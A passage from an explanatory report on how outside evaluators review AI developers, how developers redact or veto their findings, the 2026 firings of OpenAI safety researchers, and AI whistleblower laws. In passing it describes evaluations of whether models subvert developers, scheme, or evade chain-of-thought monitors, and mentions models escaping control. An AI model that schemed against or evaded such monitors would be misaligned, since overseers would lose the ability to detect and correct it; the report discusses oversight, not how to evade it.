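Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

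Both companies' answers are at least partly consistent with the Reuters account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve newcomers' reports. OpenAI's description does not fit the July and August review of its monitoring system. Reuters later reported that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions during that review.

Even a familiar evaluator can be subject to a developer's veto. On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the chapter on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August report. According to the review, Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After its comments, the three reviewers made small changes to the wording and improved some of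 the methodology, but changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced new ones, and they expected different terms in future.

A developer's veto over an evaluator's report does less harm if it is never used, but it can still influence the report. An evaluator that knows about the veto may write something the developer won't want to block. Readers who see a report without redactions can't tell whether the evaluator had nothing awkward to report or chose its words to avoid a veto.

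Evaluators had already set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

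### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters reports that Anthropic announced three levels of access for evaluators on 15 October. Evaluators on the first level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, but they may publicly challenge the redactions. The third level gives evaluators access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second level's. METR is the only evaluator at this level.

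Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, though a bank can't choose its inspectors or end their stay.

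A developer chooses its evaluators and also their level of access and publication rights. SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, is on the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. SecureBio is therefore reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to expand its rights, and Anthropic must approve the review before anyone else can read it. Anthropic may not intend to use this power, and a trial period for a new partner is normal in business, but readers of a mild review will have to wonder whether that power influenced it.

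The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide, and in December 2025 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture that includes a joint business group. This seems to be the kind of commercial tie the public letter warned against. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled how to fund evaluators, and it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

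### OpenAI's agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them, depending on the assessment, some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

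Apollo's terms are the best documented. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not lead the models to attempt subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them internally.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

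Apollo will publish two reports that include its methods, conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms come from Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

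The ban on hiding unfavourable findings is hard to enforce because the same fact can be both unfavourable and confidential. If a training method encouraged models to deceive their monitors, its details would be embarrassing but might also be a trade secret. OpenAI would then have a legitimate reason to remove them, whatever its real motive.

Apollo also accepted an unusual clause about conversations with staff. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had ignored an alert from its monitoring system, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo could establish it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

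This gives OpenAI some protection from rumour and makes a refusal visible to the public. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. With a short list of approved employees, OpenAI could infer from a request for an attestation who had talked. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, so its employees might say very little.

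The other three agreements differ a good deal. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and it has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. OpenAI said in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which makes tools for examining the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some.

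Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving staff and for giving each assessor different terms, access and time. Transluce, for instance, can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

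OpenAI says that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. That can be true even if Mowshowitz is right about the pledge, because the Accord does not specify how the reviews should work. The critics have a stronger case on access than on publication, because Apollo's right to explain what is missing goes further than what METR and Redwood had at OpenAI in the summer.

| Arrangement | Access | Can the developer block publication? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about removals? | Can the developer quit unnoticed? |
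|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 2023 | Early versions of models | Yes | Anything | Nothing without consent | Yes, since METR could disclose nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report pilot, early 2026 | Top internal models and non-public information | No | Any non-public fact about itself | That a removal mattered to the conclusions | Yes, until it clears its first fact |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | They could not independently disclose removals | Not reported |
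| Anthropic's first level | Narrow questions | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval | Not reported | Hard once it has named the evaluator |
| Anthropic's second level | More information | No | Confidential information | Can challenge removals publicly | Hard once it has named the evaluator |
| Anthropic's third level (METR) | Close to an employee's | No | Narrowly defined categories | Can challenge removals publicly | Hard, because METR's presence is public |
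| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Agreed models, periods and staff | Not the conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence | How removals affect the conclusions | Hard, because the project is public |

### What each side wants

The companies' main argument for limiting what evaluators publish is that they need to protect trade secrets. Reuters notes that technology companies typically forbid the firms they work with from sharing such information without consent. An embedded evaluator also learns much more than an ordinary contractor, and its next client may be a rival.

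Keeping a developer's secrets can also help safety. If an evaluator published the methods that make one company's research faster, other companies could use them, and everyone would have less time to prepare for more capable models. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast therefore has a reason to support some redactions that also benefit the developer.

These arguments are better reasons for removing evidence than for vetoing conclusions. Anthropic's separate reason for approving newcomers' reports is that newcomers are still learning how its models work and could make mistakes. But METR's pilot dealt with factual errors by sending the companies a draft a week ahead, and METR kept the final say.

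Anthropic has accepted narrower control in another project. It let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford study about 250,000 conversations between users and its models, using a tool that protects users' privacy. Anthropic could review their work on only four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Accuracy is the ground most open to abuse, because a disagreement about accuracy can easily be a disagreement about the conclusion.

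In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. It also wants access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. An essay in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* argues that testing a finished model is not enough to tell whether it is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Apollo wants outsiders to examine training itself, including reward signals, intermediate checkpoints and the developer's response to warning signs.

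Outsiders often need to know how a developer responded to warning signs before they can judge a safety promise. Unfortunately, the other items on Apollo's list are among the things a developer would least like a rival to see.

The evaluators accept some confidentiality. Apollo Research aims to share sensitive information with as few people as practical, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of evaluations of that developer. The dispute is mostly about who decides what is confidential and whether readers are told when something is left out. METR's right to challenge Anthropic's redactions only partly settles this, because if the two disagree about whether a redaction is necessary, readers can't see the text to judge who is right. An arbitrator trusted by both sides could read the text and decide.

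### What METR could publish in November

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included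 the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious gap because bottlenecks would largely determine whether the acceleration continues.

METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to learn from an evaluation what a model will do outside the test. When the evidence is this open to interpretation, the public needs to know an evaluator's reasons as well as its conclusion.

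Anthropic's right to redact was also broader than its October announcement suggested. METR writes that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, whereas the announcement referred to narrowly defined categories. The assessment started two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Future METR reports will show whether Anthropic keeps its narrower promise when the evidence is commercially valuable.

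METR published a disagreement with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

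METR's published view is a weak public signal, since "plausible" is far from a finding that Anthropic broke a promise. But under the 2023 terms, METR could not have published it without Anthropic's consent.

### The price of the next invitation

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. A developer therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee, but METR still needs access to models and free use of them, which only the developers can give. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

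The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how this can affect a report. OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood two days on site, which grew to six days over three trips. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

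Reuters reports that the two nonprofits then changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and that OpenAI redacted non-public information. The nonprofits stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a harsher process would deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

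This worry need not be selfish. If a harsh report led three other companies to refuse access, the public might know less. But the same reasoning counts against every harsh sentence in every report.

A rough calculation shows which claims an evaluator is most likely to leave out. Suppose it values each year of access equally, apart from a yearly discount factor of 0.9. Access from next year onwards is then worth nine times as much as a year of access today. If publishing an unflattering claim raises the chance of losing all that future access by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is equivalent to 0.9 years of access today. An important finding is probably worth that loss, but a telling detail about a manager or a missed deadline probably isn't. Evaluators would then publish their main conclusions and leave out smaller embarrassments, which is close to what METR says it did in its pilot.

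A longer contract protects an evaluator only partly. If the developer guaranteed access for the next three years, an evaluator that published the same claim would still lose about 0.66 years of access, because most of the value of access comes after those three years. A legal right to access would prevent much more of the loss. Legal protection for evaluators would too, but a developer can usually punish an evaluator simply by not inviting it back.

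Evaluators also limit what their staff say outside official reports. Under its confidentiality policy as of February 2026, METR gives unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda" and tells staff not to base comments about developers on non-public information. It also warns them against confirming that they lack access to a model, because outsiders could work out by elimination which models they do have. The policy helps METR get access, but it means outsiders can learn little from its staff's silence.

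Developers also depend on evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly promised outside review, and few organisations have METR's experience or reputation. Both companies chose METR, and if it stopped working with either, journalists would ask why. This may partly explain why it got better terms from Anthropic than SecureBio did. A little-known evaluator could leave without anyone outside noticing.

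## What keeps employees silent, and what has happened to those who spoke?

An employee who publishes an awkward finding may lose a salary, a large holding of shares and the goodwill of the few companies that do this kind of work, while an evaluator that does so may not be invited back.

### What an employee risks

Staff at AI developers sign confidentiality terms, which usually still apply after they leave. These terms protect code and model weights, but they can also cover the fact that a safety test was cancelled. A non-disparagement clause also forbids criticism, so someone could break it by repeating a true criticism from a newspaper.

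Developers also pay staff partly in shares, so bad news about the company costs them money even if nobody retaliates. Suppose an engineer who owns $2 million in shares, and will get another $1 million's worth if she stays, knows that managers skipped a safety test. Revealing this would lower the share price by 5% and raise her risk of dismissal by 20 percentage points. She would lose about $100,000 on the shares she owns and, on average, $200,000 of the shares she has yet to receive. Most of the benefit of a safer model would go to other people.

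Companies can also influence what their researchers publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do anything a human can.

### The exit agreements of 2024

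In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times later reported that the shares he stood to lose were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause, which he said he had not known about. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI power over former employees' shares. OpenAI backed down within days and later said it had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove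 it's not silencing staff* (2024).

The secrecy of the agreement mattered as much as its terms, because outsiders may take a former employee's silence as reassurance. Suppose a former employee who knows of a broken promise would criticise the company half the time if she were free to, but only one time in 20 if she had signed, and that nobody criticises a company that kept its promises. Outsiders who start with a 10% estimate of a breach should lower it to about 5% if she is free to speak and says nothing, but only to about 9.5% if she signed. Outsiders who don't know about the agreement will therefore trust the company more than they should.

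OpenAI's employees were unusually well placed to respond to this breach of trust because they could all read the same documents and many had their own shares at stake.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers said they had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to examine the company's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman to show what had changed, and Grassley's spokesperson said OpenAI had not yet supplied the documents the senator's staff wanted. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to report to any government agency.

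Press Herald reports that employees also warned that OpenAI had rushed the testing of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May launch date, despite its 2023 safety pledge to the White House. OpenAI denied cutting corners, but one of its representatives said it had "squeezed" the tests into a week. That admission made the complaint much harder to dismiss, though it did not prove that a week was too short. Five senators then asked OpenAI how it checked its own progress on its safety commitments and gave it until 13 August to answer, according to NM Political Report's *Luján, others, request info on OpenAI allegations*.

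### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, now known as "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo said in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

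1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
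4. They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter's signers offered few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, since readers could not use it to check any particular promise. But the signers objected that their agreements stopped them from giving details, and those agreements left them free to publish little more than a general warning.

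OpenAI had largely met the first request before the letter appeared. California has since passed a law that requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel, which meets part of the second request. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed and which secrets the public needed to know.

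By 2026 the debate had shifted from what former employees could say to what current employees could tell outside researchers, including researchers the company had invited in.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. All three wanted AI companies to promise to keep their models' chain of thought readable. The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and researchers use it to catch misbehaviour.

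The Wall Street Journal's account of the dismissals, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, starts with a leak. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began an investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with an outside researcher. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

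Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had been Redwood's chief scientist and a contractor on METR's investigation. Greenblatt and the researchers deny leaking anything to The Information, and each researcher gives a different reason for being fired.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public reply |
|---|---|---|---|
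| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets and had permission to talk to Greenblatt | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
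| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

On 8 October the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and other advisers. They denied mishandling sensitive information and warned that the firings were chilling safety work, according to a TechCrunch report from that day summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement.

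OpenAI's account is plausible in several respects. Someone had apparently leaked information about Astra, and a company has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs. Disappearing messages also make it harder to check whether an employee shared secrets. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad he was allowed to say so. Even Balesni said part of him wished the cause were a badly run investigation and "paranoia" after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

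But OpenAI has not publicly named any information that the researchers mishandled, and the researchers say it never gave them a written explanation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had fired people for raising concerns would have strong incentives to deny it. OpenAI would probably have denied it either way, so its denial is weak evidence.

Outsiders knew more about an earlier dismissal, enough to debate whether it was deserved. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner explicitly what he was accused of.

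The researchers' technical concern doesn't depend on why OpenAI fired them. OpenAI's safety report on Astra acknowledges "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to Understanding AI. Korbak says he had also argued inside the company that METR was getting too little access. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), in a letter sent on 9 September, before the firings, cited press reports that OpenAI had limited the investigators to data from a single week of the attack.

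### What the dismissals did to the people who stayed

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (quoted by CNBC, republished in Formosa Deportiva, 2026). This is second-hand testimony from someone in a dispute with his former employer, so it can't show how many people feel this way. But uncertainty about which conversations OpenAI punished is enough to make employees cautious, even if they don't believe the researchers' whole account.

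This uncertainty also weakens outside evaluations, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. If staff's fear of speaking cut the share of breaches an evaluator noticed from 60% to 30%, and false alarms stayed at 5%, the punishment needed to deter a breach would more than double.

The fired researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Anthropic did part of this later in October, when it gave METR employee-level access. According to the Journal, Anthropic said staff should share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures. That exclusion keeps METR from learning about some of the designs that worried the three researchers, but engineers know in advance what they may discuss.

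The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to retreat from outside evaluation. That has not happened, as OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations in November. But it kept the right to choose which employees Apollo may speak to, and Wang's worry that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on also applies to those conversations.

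### What the people who left in 2026 revealed

Several people left OpenAI early in 2026 with public complaints. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes some of them. One researcher resigned over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users. Her insight into the company's thinking was useful, but customers would see the advertisements for themselves.

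OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called this "absolutely false". As with the October dismissals, outsiders did not know whether her objection had led to her firing.

In late September David Robinson, a key figure in OpenAI's safety systems team, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). This is an experienced insider's judgement of the company's culture, but responders would need more specific evidence to decide whether OpenAI had broken a particular commitment.

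Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew the most attention. Coxon, a researcher, warned publicly that some of the people building AI saw a real chance that it would destroy humanity. The Journal reports that he resigned days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, which had shocked him. Coxon described fears within the industry, but the new facts about a developer's conduct came from METR and concerned OpenAI.

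A petition gives a rough idea of how common such fears are. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had asked the US government to slow the pace of AI development, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of staff at the leading AI companies, which implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. But signing was voluntary, and employees who didn't sign may disagree, or may agree but be afraid to sign. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen employees could distinguish these groups. It could also measure how many have seen their company break a safety commitment, which is a separate question from whether AI is advancing too fast.

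### Which episodes cost a developer something

| Episode | What outsiders could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, 2024 | The agreements and company documents | OpenAI dropped the clauses, and a senator demanded records |
| GPT-4 Omni testing, 2024 | A company representative's remark about a one-week test | Five senators asked about OpenAI's safety commitments |
| Safety executive's dismissal, 2026 | That she lost her job, but not why | OpenAI and the executive gave conflicting accounts |
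| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | METR's report on the attack that had alarmed him | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slower development |
| October dismissals, 2026 | Astra's reduced monitorability, but not the reasons for the firings | OpenAI defended itself, and a congressman promised to demand transparency |

The clearest concession came over the exit agreements, because the documents made it hard for OpenAI to deny what it had asked people to sign. The senators' letters put pressure on the company, but senators can't fine a developer or delay a model just by writing a letter.

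Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that after the October dismissals, Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company a demand for transparency. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies can't be credited to the dismissals, because the agency had confirmed it the day before they became public.

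Coxon's warning may have had the largest effect, although it's hard to separate from the effect of the Hugging Face attack. Within days, Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman promised to do the same. Both pledges could slow the companies down and reduce their control over what the public learns about them. But a general warning about AI puts pressure on every developer, including those that have kept their promises, so it gives a company little reason to keep a particular promise unless responders can also find out which companies broke theirs.

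## Whom do whistleblower laws protect, and to whom may they speak?

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco knows that her employer skipped a test that its published safety framework requires. California law forbids the employer from retaliating against her for reporting this to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or her manager. Such reports are called protected disclosures. The law does not give her this protection if she tells a journalist, a customer or an outside evaluator.

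Until recently she would have had less protection. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research organisation LawAI. Congress has instead passed separate laws for railways, food companies and other industries. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* reports that employees of publicly traded AI companies may have some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud. California already protected employees who reported violations of law, but few safety promises had been written into law.

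### The rules side by side

California changed this with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

The European Union relies on its general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, which Article 87 of the AI Act extends to breaches of that Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, runs its own reporting channel.

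Two American proposals are not yet law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much longer discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, copies much of Grassley's bill in section 113.

| | SB 53 (in force) | EU directive and AI Act (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Great American AI Act, section 113 (draft) |
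|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees may report violations under California's general law | Anyone who learned of a breach through work, including former staff, shareholders and contractors' staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | A breach of the AI Act | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness that exposes AI technology to theft | A violation of federal law on AI, and perhaps some dangers |
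| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Permitted recipients | State Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The employer's internal channel, national authorities or the AI Office | US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers and colleagues with power to act | The same as in Grassley's bill |
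| Press or public | No | Yes, under conditions | No | No |
| Effect on NDAs | The developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report | No liability for a disclosure needed to reveal a breach, and no waiver of rights | No waiver of rights by contract | No waiver of rights by contract |
| Remedies for retaliation | A lawsuit, a temporary court order, legal fees, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 | Compensation and interim relief under national law. The employer must justify its action | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |

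### When a broken promise counts

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking a promise in the framework therefore violates the law, and any employee can report the violation to a government agency. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees can also, for the first time, safely correct a company's misleading statements about its framework, though only by telling the authorities.

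Breaking a promise that a developer left out of its framework, such as one to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, would not in itself violate SB 53. To establish a violation, an employee would have to show that the developer had made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

SB 53 protects fewer people when the dangerous conduct they report breaks no law. In that case it protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the term could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks, and courts may have to decide. An accountant who saw the safety team's budget eliminated would probably not qualify.

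The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. As LawAI notes, a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however much harm it does, whereas New York protects reports of serious danger to even one person. Few engineers could say with confidence whether a new kind of failure would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

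Grassley's bill has no such threshold, but it protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Having to prove that the response was inadequate would be a serious obstacle, because an engineer who measures a dangerous ability often doesn't know what executives have decided to do about it.

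The House draft removes the danger clause. It does refer to the law that protects federal employees, which covers "substantial and specific" dangers, but it is unclear how a court would apply that reference to a private company.

Summaries also differ on how sure the employee must be. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin) describes the standard as good faith. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives is stricter. It protects reports of conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so a sincere but unreasonable suspicion would not qualify. SB 53 uses both standards. An employee may use a large developer's anonymous internal channel in good faith, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. If the company identifies her and retaliates, she could have no claim under SB 53 even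 though she used the channel properly.

### Why the press is not on the American lists

The three American texts prohibit retaliation only for reports to listed recipients, and none lists journalists, customers, investors or the public. An employee who calls a reporter would have to rely on other laws, which may occasionally help.

When an employee reports to an authorized investigator, SB 53 requires that investigator to be another covered employee. An engineer who tells METR about a skipped test therefore has no protection under SB 53, even if her employer has agreed to such conversations. The National Law Review's summary describes "authorized investigators" as recipients, which might suggest that an employee could speak to an outside investigator. Section 113 of the House draft also leaves evaluators off its list of recipients, although other parts of the draft would require developers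 to hire outside auditors.

The EU directive protects some public disclosures. Under Article 15, an employee may go public if she first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, normally three months. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because the authority was colluding with the company.

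Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add similar conditions to Grassley's bill, with an exception for classified information. They argue that otherwise an employee whose report leads to no action must either keep quiet or lose all protection. They also think that letting her warn the public could be an alternative to heavier regulation.

The strongest argument against this is that it could expose trade secrets. LawAI's guide warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies steal model weights and research secrets by hiring their rivals' staff. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research, and published details of a dangerous ability could help others reproduce it. Employees might also be wrong to think the authorities are useless.

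As with evaluators' reports, these are better arguments for withholding technical details than for hiding a breach. Once the authorities have had time to act, a law could protect an employee who says only that the company skipped a required test. The company could still dispute the accusation.

### What happens to a nondisclosure agreement

SB 53 would now forbid exit agreements like those OpenAI used until 2024, to the extent that they stopped a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General or another permitted recipient. It would not, by itself, cancel a clause against criticising the company in a newspaper. Its definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees, whereas both federal texts explicitly include them.

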